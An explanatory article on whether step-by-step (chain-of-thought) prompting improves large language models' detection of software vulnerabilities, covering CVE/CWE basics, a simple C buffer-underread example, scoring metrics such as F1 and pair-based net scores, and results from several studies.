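# Does step-by-step prompting help large language models detect software vulnerabilities?

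## What is step-by-step prompting, and what is the model asked to find?

Step-by-step prompting gets a large language model to write out intermediate reasoning before answering. A large language model is a program that has learned, from very large amounts of text, to continue whatever text it receives. The text a user supplies is the prompt. Researchers mostly call the technique chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting. It became popular in 2022 through work on arithmetic word problems, and security researchers soon tried it on vulnerability detection, which means deciding whether a piece of code contains a flaw that an attacker could use. Sheng, Chen and colleagues surveyed 58 studies in *LLMs in Software Security* (2025) and found that the technique was common practice in that field by early 2025.

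### Vulnerabilities, CVE and CWE

A vulnerability is a weakness in the logic of software or hardware that harms confidentiality, integrity or availability when someone exploits it, according to *Vulnerabilities* (2022), a page of the National Vulnerability Database from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A login form that accepts any password fits this definition, but a misspelt menu item is only a bug because it harms none of the three.

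Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a public list of individual software vulnerabilities. Each entry covers one flaw in particular versions of a particular product and gives it an identifier, so that people discussing it can be sure they mean the same flaw. For example, Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in a Java logging library, is CVE-2021-44228. Kaniewski, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models*, put the number of new entries in 2024 at over 40,000.

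The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a list of types of weakness. *New to CWE*, an introduction from MITRE, the non-profit organisation that maintains the list, describes a weakness as a condition that could contribute to a vulnerability, and one that developers often introduce while writing the product. CWE-798, for example, covers passwords and keys written directly in the source code, and CWE-787 covers writing outside the bounds of a piece of memory. MITRE started the list in 2006 and has since recorded nearly 1,000 software weaknesses. A CVE entry is roughly a single case of a CWE type, though one case can involve several types: the National Vulnerability Database files Log4Shell under both improper input validation (CWE-20) and uncontrolled resource consumption (CWE-400), as Sheng and colleagues note.

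Detection researchers use both the CVE and CWE lists. They can often trace a CVE entry to the code change that fixed the flaw, then label the version of the function before the fix vulnerable and the fixed version safe. They can use CWE numbers to sort their results by type of weakness, or to tell the model in the prompt which types to look for.

### One function in, one verdict out

Kaniewski and colleagues distinguish vulnerability detection (deciding whether code is vulnerable) from localization (finding where the vulnerability is), severity estimation and repair. Detection comes first, and Sheng and colleagues formalise it as binary classification. A detector *D* takes source code *C* and returns *Y* = *D*(*C*), where *Y* is 1 if the code is vulnerable and 0 if it is not. In function-level detection, *C* is a single function, a named block of code that does one job, without the files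 around it. Most datasets consist of functions or files, and C and C++ are the most common languages. Neither language checks by default whether a program reads or writes outside the memory it has set aside, so the programmer has to.

*To Err is Machine* (Steenhoek, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) uses a flaw of this kind to show what detection requires. The function below is a simplified example of the same flaw. It is meant to remove the newline character at the end of a line of text.

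```c
1  void strip_newline(char *line) {
2      int len = strlen(line);
3      if (line[len - 1] == '\n')
4          line[len - 1] = '\0';
5  }
```

C counts positions from 0, so the last character of a five-character string sits at position 4, and `len - 1` is the right index for any string with at least one character in it. An empty string has length 0. The index is then −1, and line 3 reads the memory just before the buffer, the stretch of memory that holds the text. If the byte there happens to be a newline, line 4 overwrites it. The patch adds a length check to line 3:

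```c
3      if (len > 0 && line[len - 1] == '\n')
```

The mistake is ordinary. MITRE illustrates a closely related one with a function that trims trailing whitespace by stepping backwards through a string. If the string contains only whitespace, the function steps past the beginning.

Steenhoek and colleagues break the reviewer's work into three steps, which on `strip_newline` go as follows.

1. Locate the relevant statements. These are the measurement of the string in line 2 and the accesses in lines 3 and 4.
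2. Understand what they do. `strlen` returns 0 for an empty string, and nothing in the function rules out an empty string.
3. Connect the facts. A length of 0 gives an index of −1, which lies outside the buffer, so the function is vulnerable.

On the patched version, the reviewer also finds the check `len > 0` in the second step. C stops evaluating the condition if that check fails, so an empty string never reaches the access, and the reviewer concludes that the function is safe. Because only this check separates the two versions, a detector that merely associates `strlen` and a subtraction with danger will flag both. Some researchers therefore use a pair test, which credits a model only if it flags the vulnerable version and clears the patched one. Real functions are also longer than this example. Those in SVEN, the benchmark of real C and C++ code that Steenhoek and colleagues used, average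 168 lines, and the check may be far from the access it protects.

### Four ways to ask

There are four basic ways to prompt a model about `strip_newline`, depending on whether the prompt contains solved examples and whether it asks the model to work in steps. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) shows the same four side by side for arithmetic.

| Prompt | Solved examples in the prompt | Request about `strip_newline` | What the model writes before its verdict |
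|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | None | "Is the following function buggy?" | Nothing |
| Few-shot | Several other functions, each with a bare "yes" or "no" | The same question | Nothing |
| Zero-shot step-by-step | None | The same question, then "Let's think step by step" | Steps of its own devising |
| Few-shot step-by-step | Several other functions, each with written reasoning and then "yes" or "no" | The same question | Steps modelled on the examples |

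The question in the table is the one Steenhoek and colleagues used, with an added request to answer yes or no. They also tried "vulnerable" in place of "buggy", which did worse in a pilot. For the few-shot prompts, they tried one to ten examples and chose six.

One of their worked examples, about a different overflow, shows what the last row adds. Its reasoning is that a buffer has size 10, an index can take any value from 0 to 100, and the code uses this index to access the buffer, so it may run past the buffer's bounds. The verdict that the example is buggy comes after these steps. A model that follows the pattern on `strip_newline` would write that line 2 measures the string, that the length may be 0, and that line 3 would then use index −1, before answering "yes". However, Steenhoek and colleagues attached reasoning only to the vulnerable examples and gave the safe ones a bare answer.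 A model could learn from this to associate steps with "yes", so the comparison isolates the effect of the steps less cleanly than the table might suggest.

Without examples, the model has no reasoning to copy and no answer format to follow. Kojima and colleagues dealt with this by prompting the model twice. The first prompt ends in "Let's think step by step", and the model writes its reasoning. The second contains the original question, that reasoning and a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is", and the model completes the phrase with its answer.

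In step-by-step prompting, the model writes its reasoning before its verdict. The prompt can ask for general steps, as "Let's think step by step" does, which would work equally well for an arithmetic problem. It can also give security-specific steps, telling the model to find the risky statements, trace the data that reaches them and look for a check along the way, as a reviewer would.

### Where the idea came from

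Language models wrote out intermediate steps before the technique had its current name, and some of this early work involved code. The survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) credits Nye and colleagues with "scratchpads", in which a model writes down intermediate computations, with a particular focus on programs.

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put the steps into the examples of a few-shot prompt. They added written reasoning between the question and answer that each example ordinarily contains. In their best-known example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys two cans of 3, and the question is how many he has now. Before the answer, 11, the example explains that the cans hold 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. They wrote eight such examples by hand and used them for four of their five arithmetic benchmarks.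 With PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the score on the GSM8K set of math word problems rose from 17.9% to about 57%.

They also tested why step-by-step prompting helped. In one variant, the model wrote a row of dots the same length as the equation it would have needed, then the answer. In another, it gave the answer first and the reasoning afterwards. Neither did noticeably better than ordinary prompting. The model therefore needed to write out meaningful steps before the answer, since neither extra output nor a reminder of relevant knowledge was enough.

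Kojima and colleagues then dropped the examples altogether. Their results with text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the GPT-3 family, cover all four prompts on two sets of word problems:

| Prompt | MultiArith, % correct | GSM8K, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 17.7 | 10.4 |
| Few-shot, 8 examples | 33.8 | 15.6 |
| Zero-shot step-by-step | 78.7 | 40.7 |
| Few-shot step-by-step, 8 examples | 93.0 | 48.7 |

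On MultiArith, giving the model eight examples without steps raised its score by 16 points, while using one sentence to elicit steps, with no examples, raised it by 61. This suggests that the steps helped much more than the examples.

Vulnerability detection, unlike arithmetic, is a yes-or-no task, so the two yes-or-no tests that Kojima and colleagues also ran are more instructive here. StrategyQA contains questions that call for background knowledge, such as whether a pear would sink in water. When the phrase used to extract the answer was "The answer is", the zero-shot prompt scored 54.3% and the step-by-step prompt 52.3%. With a different phrase, the scores were 12.7% and 54.8%, but that gain came from the badly worded baseline. Coin Flip tests whether the model can tell if a coin is still heads up after four people have each flipped it or left it alone. With "The answer is", the zero-shot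 prompt scored 53.8% and the step-by-step prompt 87.8%. So step-by-step prompting can help with a yes-or-no question when the answer depends on following several steps in order.

People expected code analysis to be more like the coin example than the pear example, partly because Wei and colleagues had suggested that their method might in principle apply to any task that people can solve through language, and had found larger gains on more complicated problems. Finding the flaw in `strip_newline` takes several linked inferences. Written steps could also give a human reviewer a chance to see where the reasoning went wrong, which a bare "yes" cannot.

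In the same experiments, Wei and colleagues saw gains only in models of around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models produced fluent but illogical steps and did worse than with ordinary prompting. On problems that took a single step, performance improved very little or got worse. Code poses a further difficulty because it leaves out facts that the model needs. The tennis-ball question states every quantity, but to analyze `strip_newline` the model must already know that `strlen` returns 0 for an empty string and that C does not reject an index of −1. Dividing the problem into steps helps little if the model gets one of these facts wrong.

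### Fine-tuning and reasoning models

Fine-tuning is another way to adapt a model to a task. It means training the model further on labelled examples, in this case functions marked vulnerable or safe. This changes the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output. Prompting does not change the weights. Wei and colleagues saw this as an advantage, because one model can then perform many tasks without a large training set for each.

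A reasoning model is trained to produce long reasoning before it answers, whether or not the prompt asks for it. Steenhoek and colleagues named OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 as examples and considered them a promising approach to vulnerability detection. Such a model reasons about `strip_newline` even when the user asks only for a yes or no, so a zero-shot prompt does not prevent step-by-step reasoning.

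The two remaining questions are whether asking for steps helps a model tell vulnerable code from safe code and, if so, whether it still offers an advantage when the alternative is a larger model, a model that reasons by default, or one fine-tuned for the task.

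## How is detection scored, and how can the score show a gain that is not there?

Whether step-by-step prompting helps depends partly on how researchers measure improvement. A new prompt can make a model better at telling vulnerable functions from safe ones, or it can make the model answer "vulnerable" more often regardless of the code. Some of the most common scores rise in both cases.

### Counting verdicts

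A detector is right when it flags a vulnerable function (a true positive, TP) or clears a safe one (a true negative, TN). It is wrong when it flags a safe function (a false positive, FP) or clears a vulnerable one (a false negative, FN). *From Lab to Reality* (Lu and Lagaisse, 2025) gives the standard formulas for the first four scores below. Balanced accuracy uses the same counts.

| Score | Formula | Meaning |
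|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all functions | Share of all verdicts that are right |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | Share of flagged functions that are vulnerable |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | Share of vulnerable functions that the model flags |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | Harmonic mean of precision and recall |
| Balanced accuracy | ½ × [TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)] | Average of the accuracy on vulnerable and on safe functions |

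Suppose that 20 of 1,000 functions are vulnerable, and that a detector flags 100 functions, including 15 of the 20. Its precision is 15%, its recall 75% and its F1 0.25. Its accuracy is 91%, but a detector that flagged nothing would reach 98%. Lu and Lagaisse got a similarly misleading accuracy when they trained VulBERTa, a small model specialised in C and C++, on the BigVul dataset, where about 6% of the functions are vulnerable. VulBERTa reached an accuracy of 94.4% with an F1 of 0.002.

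A detector that labels every function safe gets an F1 of zero, but F1 also depends heavily on the share of functions in the test that are vulnerable. If the detector above were tested on 20 vulnerable and 20 safe functions and made mistakes at the same rates, its F1 would be 0.82 instead of 0.25, while its balanced accuracy would stay at 83%. F1 scores from datasets with different shares of vulnerable functions are therefore not comparable.

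In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) object to F1 because it combines false alarms and missed vulnerabilities in one number. Most real code is safe, they argue, so a tool's main difficulty is avoiding too many false alarms. They propose the Vulnerability Detection Score, which is the share of vulnerable functions a detector misses when its threshold is set to flag at most 0.5% of safe ones. This score suits a fine-tuned model that outputs a probability, but not a prompted model that answers only yes or no, because that model has no threshold to adjust.

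### Scoring pairs

Ding and colleagues also introduced the pair test, which several later benchmarks use. The model receives the two versions separately, so its verdicts can combine in four ways.

| Outcome | Vulnerable version | Patched version |
|---|---|---|
| Both right (pair-correct) | Flagged | Cleared |
| Both flagged | Flagged | Flagged |
| Both cleared | Cleared | Cleared |
| Reversed | Cleared | Flagged |

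Most authors report the pair-correct share. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, also subtract the reversed share from it and call the result the net score. A model that answers at random will get about as many pairs exactly backwards as it gets right, so the number of reversed pairs estimates how many correct pairs came from luck.

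The net score, pair-correct minus reversed, is a rescaled form of balanced accuracy. The model flags the vulnerable version in pair-correct and both-flagged pairs, so recall is the sum of those two shares. It flags the safe version in reversed and both-flagged pairs, so the false positive rate is the sum of those two. Subtracting the false positive rate from recall cancels the both-flagged pairs and leaves the net score. Balanced accuracy on pairs is 50% plus half the net score, so a net score of 10 points corresponds to a balanced accuracy of 55%.

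### Why older datasets misled, and how PrimeVul was built

Detection scores are unreliable when the labels are wrong, and many labels in older datasets were wrong. The makers of most large datasets took each commit (a recorded change to a program's code) that fixed a vulnerability and automatically labelled every function it changed as vulnerable before the commit and safe after it. But programmers often change other code in the same commit, so harmless functions were labelled vulnerable too.

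Ding and colleagues took 50 functions labelled vulnerable from each of several datasets and checked them by hand. In Devign, a widely used dataset also known as CodeXGLUE, only 24% were vulnerable, and 58% had nothing to do with security. In SVEN, which experts had labelled by hand, 94% were vulnerable, but the dataset contains only about 1,600 functions. For BigVul and DiverseVul, Ding and colleagues cite an earlier check that found 25% and 60% of such labels correct. These figures depend on how strict the checker is. Croft and colleagues had earlier accepted 80% of the Devign labels they sampled, partly because they counted a function as vulnerable if it called a vulnerable function. Ding and colleagues required the function itself to be a security risk.

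Duplicates can also inflate scores, because a model trained on one copy of a function can recognise another copy in the test without analysing it. Ignoring differences in spacing, Ding and colleagues found that 18.9% of the vulnerable test functions in CVEfixes, and 12.7% of those in BigVul, also appeared in the training data. BigVul also contained identical functions with opposite labels. Most researchers split their data at random, so a model could be trained on later code and tested on earlier code. For example, the patched version of a function could be in the training set and its vulnerable version in the test set.

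PrimeVul is the dataset that Ding and colleagues built to avoid these problems. They merged four older collections (BigVul, CrossVul, CVEfixes and DiverseVul), left out Devign, and removed functions that differed only in spacing. They then labelled a function vulnerable only if it met one of two conditions:

- It was the only function that a security-related commit changed.
- The description in the National Vulnerability Database named the function, or named its file and the commit changed no other function in that file.

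In hand checks of 50 functions each, these rules were 86% and 92% accurate. Roughly one vulnerable label in ten is therefore wrong, give or take several points because the samples were so small. The resulting dataset has 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 safe functions from 755 projects. Ding and colleagues split it by date, with the oldest 80% for training, the next 10% for validation and the most recent 10% for testing, and kept all functions from one commit together.

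Changing the dataset greatly affected scores. StarCoder2, a code model with 7 billion parameters, reached an F1 of 0.68 on BigVul after fine-tuning on BigVul, but only 0.03 on PrimeVul.

For the pair test, Ding and colleagues kept pairs whose two versions share at least 80% of their text. The test portion contains 564 such pairs, though Cichoń and Dmitruk, who removed exact duplicates, count 435. PrimeVul's precautions mainly prevent leaks between its training and test functions. A commercial model may still have been trained on the same public code, along with the fix.

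### A detector that ignores the code

Even with good labels, a score can reward the wrong thing. For example, a detector could ignore the code and flag each function independently with probability *p*. For a pair, the chances are as follows.

- It flags both versions with probability *p* × *p* = *p*².
- It clears both with probability (1 − *p*)².
- It flags the vulnerable version and clears the patched one with probability *p*(1 − *p*).
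- It clears the vulnerable version and flags the patched one with probability (1 − *p*)*p*, which is the same number.

The expected net score is therefore *p*(1 − *p*) − *p*(1 − *p*) = 0, whatever *p* is.

F1 behaves differently. If half the functions in a test are vulnerable, half of those the detector flags will be vulnerable too, so its precision is ½. Its recall is *p*. Substituting these into the formula gives

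F1 = 2 × ½ × *p* / (½ + *p*) = 2*p* / (1 + 2*p*),

which rises with *p* until it reaches 0.67 for a detector that flags everything.

| Flag probability *p* | Pair-correct | Reversed | Both flagged | Net score | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 9% | 1% | 0 | 50% | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 9% | 9% | 81% | 0 | 50% | 0.64 |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 50% | 0.67 |

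If a new prompt raises *p* from 0.5 to 0.9, F1 rises from 0.50 to 0.64. That would look like a solid improvement in a results table, but the detector still ignores the code. Cichoń and Dmitruk point to a real example in the results table of Vul-RAG, a 2024 detection system, where the highest F1, 0.67, belongs to a baseline that calls every function vulnerable and so gets no pairs right.

Pair-correct is a better guide, but it can also mislead. If a detector flags code too often, a prompt that made it flag less, lowering *p* from 0.9 to 0.5, would raise pair-correct from 9% to 25% without improving discrimination. The net score and balanced accuracy would not change.

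F1 is barely inflated when vulnerable functions are rare, because precision is then very low however many functions the detector flags. In VentiVul, a test set that Lu and Lagaisse built from recent flaws in Linux and Chromium, 263 of 13,326 functions are vulnerable, or about 2%. On this set, the coin-tossing detector would have an F1 of 0.038 at *p* = 0.5 and 0.039 at *p* = 0.9. Lu and Lagaisse tested four language models with three prompts, and the highest F1 was 0.054 when they counted unreadable answers as wrong.

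### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on PrimeVul's pairs

Ding and colleagues tried step-by-step prompting on the 564 test pairs with two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both models are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but they show how much the choice of score can affect the conclusion. The first four columns of figures in the table below come from Ding and colleagues, and the other three are calculated from those four.

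| Model and prompt | Pair-correct, % | Both flagged, % | Both cleared, % | Reversed, % | Net score | Flag rate, % | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, two-shot | 5.67 | 13.83 | 77.84 | 2.66 | 3.0 | 18 | 0.29 |
| GPT-3.5, step-by-step | 6.21 | 4.79 | 83.51 | 5.50 | 0.7 | 11 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4, two-shot | 5.14 | 71.63 | 21.45 | 1.77 | 3.4 | 75 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4, step-by-step | 12.94 | 54.26 | 24.47 | 8.33 | 4.6 | 65 | 0.58 |
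| Random guess | 22.70 | 26.24 | 26.42 | 24.65 | −2.0 | 50 | 0.49 |

With step-by-step prompting, GPT-4's pair-correct share more than doubled, from 5.14% to 12.94%. Ding and colleagues called this progress slight but encouraging. However, the reversed share also rose, from 1.77% to 8.33%, so the net score rose only from 3.4 to 4.6. F1 fell because GPT-4 flagged fewer functions.

With the two-shot prompt, GPT-4 gave the two versions different verdicts in 39 pairs, getting 29 right and 10 backwards. With the step-by-step prompt, it did so in 120 pairs, getting 73 right and 47 backwards. The net increase of 81 pairs consisted of 44 more correct pairs and 37 more reversed ones, which is close to the even split expected from coin tosses.

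GPT-4's remaining gain of 1.2 points is within sampling noise. The standard error of a net score on *n* pairs is √[(*c* + *r* − (*c* − *r*)²) / *n*], where *c* is the pair-correct share and *r* the reversed share. For GPT-4, this is 1.1 points with the two-shot prompt and 1.9 with the step-by-step prompt. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the gain is about 2.2 points. They may not be independent, because both prompts ran on the same pairs, but the totals alone are not enough to calculate how much this changes the standard error. GPT-3.5's drop in net score from 3.0 to 0.7 is also within sampling noise.

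Ding and colleagues also concluded that GPT-4 did no better than random guessing, since a random guesser got 22.70% of pairs right. But the guesser also got 24.65% backwards, and its expected net score is zero. GPT-4's net score was slightly above zero with either prompt, by more than twice its standard error. So GPT-4 could distinguish the two versions slightly better than chance, and there is no clear sign that the step-by-step prompt changed this.

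The experiment also did not compare step-by-step prompting with a plain question. The baseline prompt contained two solved examples, one safe and one vulnerable, and told the model to reply with only its choice. A difference in results between the prompts could come from the examples as well as from the steps.

### The same pattern in newer models

In September 2026, Cichoń and Dmitruk tested how much a score depends on how researchers measure it. They gave 68 models the same prompt, took three answers per function, and used the majority verdict. They used online services to test seven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8, on six sets of pairs, five of them published benchmarks and one a new set pooled from several sources. They ran the other 61 models, all open, themselves and tested them only on 1,000 pairs from the pooled set.

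Cichoń and Dmitruk computed F1 and the pair outcomes for each of the 42 combinations of seven models and six sets. They then compared rankings using a correlation that equals 1 when two scores put the combinations in the same order and is near 0 when the orders are unrelated. F1 had a correlation of +0.86 with the both-flagged share, but only +0.16 with pair-correct (95% interval −0.16 to +0.46). A high F1 thus indicated that a model flagged both versions of many pairs, but gave almost no indication of whether the model could tell them apart.

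Five of the seven models on the pooled set illustrate this:

| Model | Pair-correct, % | Both flagged, % | Reversed, % | Net score | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4 | 53.0 | 3.7 | 21.7 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7 | 53.3 | 1.9 | 15.8 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.7 | 44.3 | 11.2 | 9.5 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1 | 81.9 | 1.9 | 9.2 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8.2 | 67.4 | 5.6 | 2.6 | 0.61 |

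GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.3 have the same F1 after rounding, but GPT-5.2's net score is less than half of Grok 4.3's. DeepSeek-V3.2 nearly matches Claude Opus 4.8 on F1 but is far behind it on net score. Qwen3-8B ranks above Opus on pair-correct alone, but falls below it once reversed pairs count, because Qwen3-8B reversed about six times as many pairs as Opus.

For 37 of the 68 models, the 95% interval for the net score included zero, so on this evidence they cannot be distinguished from a detector that ignores the difference between the two versions. Their flag rates ranged from 3% to 100%, so they would look very different from one another on F1 alone.

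Unlike the coin-tossing detector, which decides the two versions independently, 64 of the 68 models gave both versions the same verdict more often than independence would predict. Cichoń and Dmitruk conclude that the verdict depends mostly on the text the two versions share.

Suppose the flag probability *q* varies from pair to pair with the shared text but is the same for both versions within a pair. The pair-correct and reversed shares then both equal the average of *q*(1 − *q*), which is *p*(1 − *p*) minus the variance of *q*, where *p* is the average flag rate. Variation in *q* therefore lowers both shares equally and leaves the net score at zero. This explains how 65 of the 68 models could score below a fair coin's 25% on pair-correct, even though many of them discriminated better than a coin does.

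The study has limits. All its pairs are C or C++ functions, and some may be impossible to decide without the surrounding code. Most of the pairs come from public sources older than the models, so the models may have seen them in training. Cichoń and Dmitruk also used a single prompt, which asked for the verdict first and a short justification afterwards. They did not vary its wording, so their results show how to read a comparison between prompts without supplying one. (They also varied output length, compared models of different sizes and examined the models' internal activations.)

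### Answers without a readable verdict

Step-by-step prompts also make scoring harder, because the verdict has to be extracted from a longer answer, and some answers contain no verdict. Researchers can drop these answers or count them as wrong, and that choice can determine whether a prompt appears to help.

Lu and Lagaisse's results show that dropping unreadable answers can make a loss look like a gain. One of their prompts listed security considerations, such as attacker-controlled inputs and missing checks, before asking for a verdict. With Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, this prompt raised F1 from 0.055 to 0.082 over the plain question when they dropped unreadable answers, but lowered it from 0.037 to 0.030 when they counted them as wrong. The number of correct pairs fell from 8 to 4 out of 263. Lu and Lagaisse called the prompt chain-of-thought, but it required only a label in a fixed format, so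 it was hardly a test of written reasoning.

Another option is to have a second language model read each answer and decide what verdict the answer reached. Cichoń and Dmitruk compared this with reading a required verdict line. For the median model, pair-correct changed by 0.1 of a percentage point, but for individual models the change ranged from −11 to +17 points. The large shifts occurred where the verdict line was missing or contradicted the rest of the answer. When the line was missing, the second model nearly always supplied a verdict.

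### Variation from run to run

A language model's output is usually partly random, so the same prompt can produce different verdicts. Cichoń and Dmitruk estimated this effect by randomly picking one of the three answers they had for each function. On a benchmark of 200 pairs, pair-correct varied with a standard deviation of 0.9 to 2.2 percentage points, and they treat differences of 3 points between models on such a benchmark as noise. The uncertainty from which pairs are in the benchmark is larger, at about 5 points either way.

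Results can vary much more between runs when a model searches whole files and must identify a particular flaw. Simecek, Cadek and Buran (2026), in *Silent Failures in LLM Vulnerability Detection*, a workshop paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), ran 50 models ten times each on 50 public CVEs. In a single run, the best model could be expected to find 26.7 of the 50. That figure is weak evidence about detection in general, because they chose vulnerabilities that models had found on some runs and missed on others.

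*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) found considerable instability in cases that were not selected for it. The study ran ten inexpensive models four times each on 95 CVEs, with and without an added security briefing. In 62% of the cases where a model found a vulnerability at all, it did so in only one to three of the four identical runs. All the authors worked for or with AISLE, a company that sells AI vulnerability detection, and the company's own system had discovered the 95 flaws. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) reports similar instability in a different scanner. Ten identical runs on one version of Pillow, an image-processing library, produced 243 distinct findings, of which 56 appeared in every run and 55 in only one.

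A single run of each prompt is therefore weak evidence that one is better. Running a prompt several times helps if the competing prompt gets the same number of runs and the scoring penalises false alarms. HoF-Bench does not measure false alarms, since every case in it contains a known vulnerability. Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues found that four runs together uncovered 12 to 20 more CVEs per model than one run, but part of any such increase comes from having more chances to flag something. For example, if the coin-tossing detector flags half of all functions on each run, and researchers count a function as flagged when any of four runs flags it, its flag rate rises to 94% and its F1 on balanced data rises from 0.50 to 0.65, while its net score stays at zero.

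## Does asking for steps beat asking directly or giving examples?

General step-by-step prompts help some models and harm about as many. In the largest comparison, their average effect is close to zero. One study reports a large gain, but most of it comes from an implausibly low baseline.

To isolate the effect of the steps, researchers need to compare two prompts that differ only in the steps. They can ask the same question with and without a request for steps, or give the same solved examples with and without written reasoning.

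### Ten models on five datasets

Nong, Yi and colleagues (2026) made the widest comparison in *Assessing and Improving Prompting Large Language Models for Software Vulnerability Analysis*, testing ten models on C and C++ functions. The models date from 2023 and 2024 and range from small open ones such as Llama 2 7B to commercial ones such as GPT-4o. In the direct prompt, the researchers asked "Does the following code have exploitable vulnerabilities?" and told the model to check whether an attacker could exploit the flaw in practice.

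The few-shot prompt put 20 solved examples before this question. Ten were vulnerable, two for each of five memory-related CWE types, and ten were safe. The step-by-step prompt, which Nong and colleagues call "naive CoT", used the same examples but added a line-by-line description of the code to each. When writing these descriptions, they had to explain every statement in order and try to point out abnormal behaviour. They could not infer how data or control passes between statements unless the syntax made this explicit, as a loop condition does.

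In such a description of `strip_newline`, line 2 stores the length of the string, line 3 compares a character with a newline, and line 4 replaces that character. The flaw is that a length of 0 in line 2 makes the index in line 3 equal to −1, and the description would omit this connection. Naive CoT is therefore a weak form of step-by-step prompting. Nong and colleagues made it weak on purpose, to find out whether summarising code in order is enough, and compared it with a security-specific prompt in which they asked for such connections.

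Their broadest test, PrimeVul-Full, has 435 vulnerable functions covering 62 CWE types and 15,920 safe functions. They reported the F1 scores below. The balanced accuracies are calculated from their precision and recall and the ratio of vulnerable to safe functions.

| Model | F1, direct | F1, few-shot | F1, naive CoT | Balanced accuracy, direct, % | Balanced accuracy, few-shot, % | Balanced accuracy, naive CoT, % |
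|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 0.340 | 0.308 | 0.282 | 77.7 | 74.4 | 71.9 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.182 | 0.153 | 0.173 | 57.6 | 56.1 | 56.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.043 | 0.115 | 0.193 | 51.0 | 53.8 | 56.2 |
| GPT-4o | 0.191 | 0.278 | 0.104 | 58.4 | 58.3 | 53.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.138 | 0.101 | 0.177 | 57.4 | 55.4 | 60.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.167 | 0.171 | 0.202 | 61.3 | 63.6 | 73.5 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.089 | 0.084 | 0.097 | 53.9 | 53.6 | 53.7 |
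| CodeLlama 13B | 0.067 | 0.077 | 0.050 | 52.0 | 52.6 | 51.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 0.124 | 0.124 | 0.070 | 55.2 | 53.9 | 51.9 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 0.085 | 0.033 | 0.115 | 52.7 | 50.6 | 56.1 |
| Average | 0.143 | 0.144 | 0.146 | 57.7 | 57.2 | 58.4 |

Compared with the direct question, naive CoT raised F1 in five models and lowered it in five. Plain few-shot prompting also raised F1 in five models and lowered it in five, though Qwen2.5-Coder's gain is too small to show after rounding. Average F1 is almost identical for the three prompts. Naive CoT also brought no overall gain in balanced accuracy, raising it in four models and lowering it in six.

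Some individual changes are large. Llama 2 13B gained 12 points of balanced accuracy with naive CoT. It flagged 58% of the vulnerable functions instead of 28%, while its false positive rate rose only from about 6% to 11%. GPT-3.5 also improved, but it had flagged only 3% of the vulnerable functions when asked directly.

The other four datasets, each with only five CWE types, are VulChecker, a combination of BigVul and CVEfixes, a subset of PrimeVul, and a "zero-day" set of 103 vulnerabilities published after the models' training data ended. Naive CoT had a higher F1 than the direct question in 20 of the 50 combinations of model and dataset. Few-shot prompting beat the direct question in 25 and tied in one. Naive CoT beat few-shot prompting with the same examples in 21, and this comparison best isolates the effect of the steps.

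Nong and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in F1 for any of these three comparisons (*p* = 0.37, 0.34 and 0.15). They also compared the prompts on the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures the correlation between verdicts and labels and is zero for a detector that ignores the code. On this score, few-shot prompting did significantly better than the direct question (*p* = 0.016), though the effect was small, and naive CoT did not (*p* = 0.54). They ran dozens of such tests, so a single *p*-value of 0.016 is only weak evidence that examples help.

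Naive CoT had fairly consistent effects in particular models, although the average effect is near zero. GPT-3.5 did better with it on all five datasets, while Gemini, Claude 3 and Qwen2.5-Coder did worse on all five. GPT-4o improved on the four narrower datasets, for example from 0.10 to 0.55 on VulChecker and from 0.19 to 0.51 on the PrimeVul subset, but got worse on PrimeVul-Full.

One possible reason is that the solved examples matched the CWE types in the narrower datasets, but ten vulnerable examples could cover only a few of the 62 types in PrimeVul-Full. Poor coverage cannot be the full explanation, because the same examples without descriptions raised GPT-4o's F1 on PrimeVul-Full from 0.19 to 0.28, and adding the descriptions lowered it to 0.10.

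A model can summarize code in detail and still miss a vulnerability. For example, the function `esp_do_dma` copies data into a command buffer without checking that the data fits. Asked directly, GPT-3.5 replied that it could not determine whether the code was vulnerable. With naive CoT, it described the function in eleven numbered points and noted that some definitions were missing, but it never compared the amount of data with the size of the buffer, and it concluded that the code had no exploitable vulnerability.

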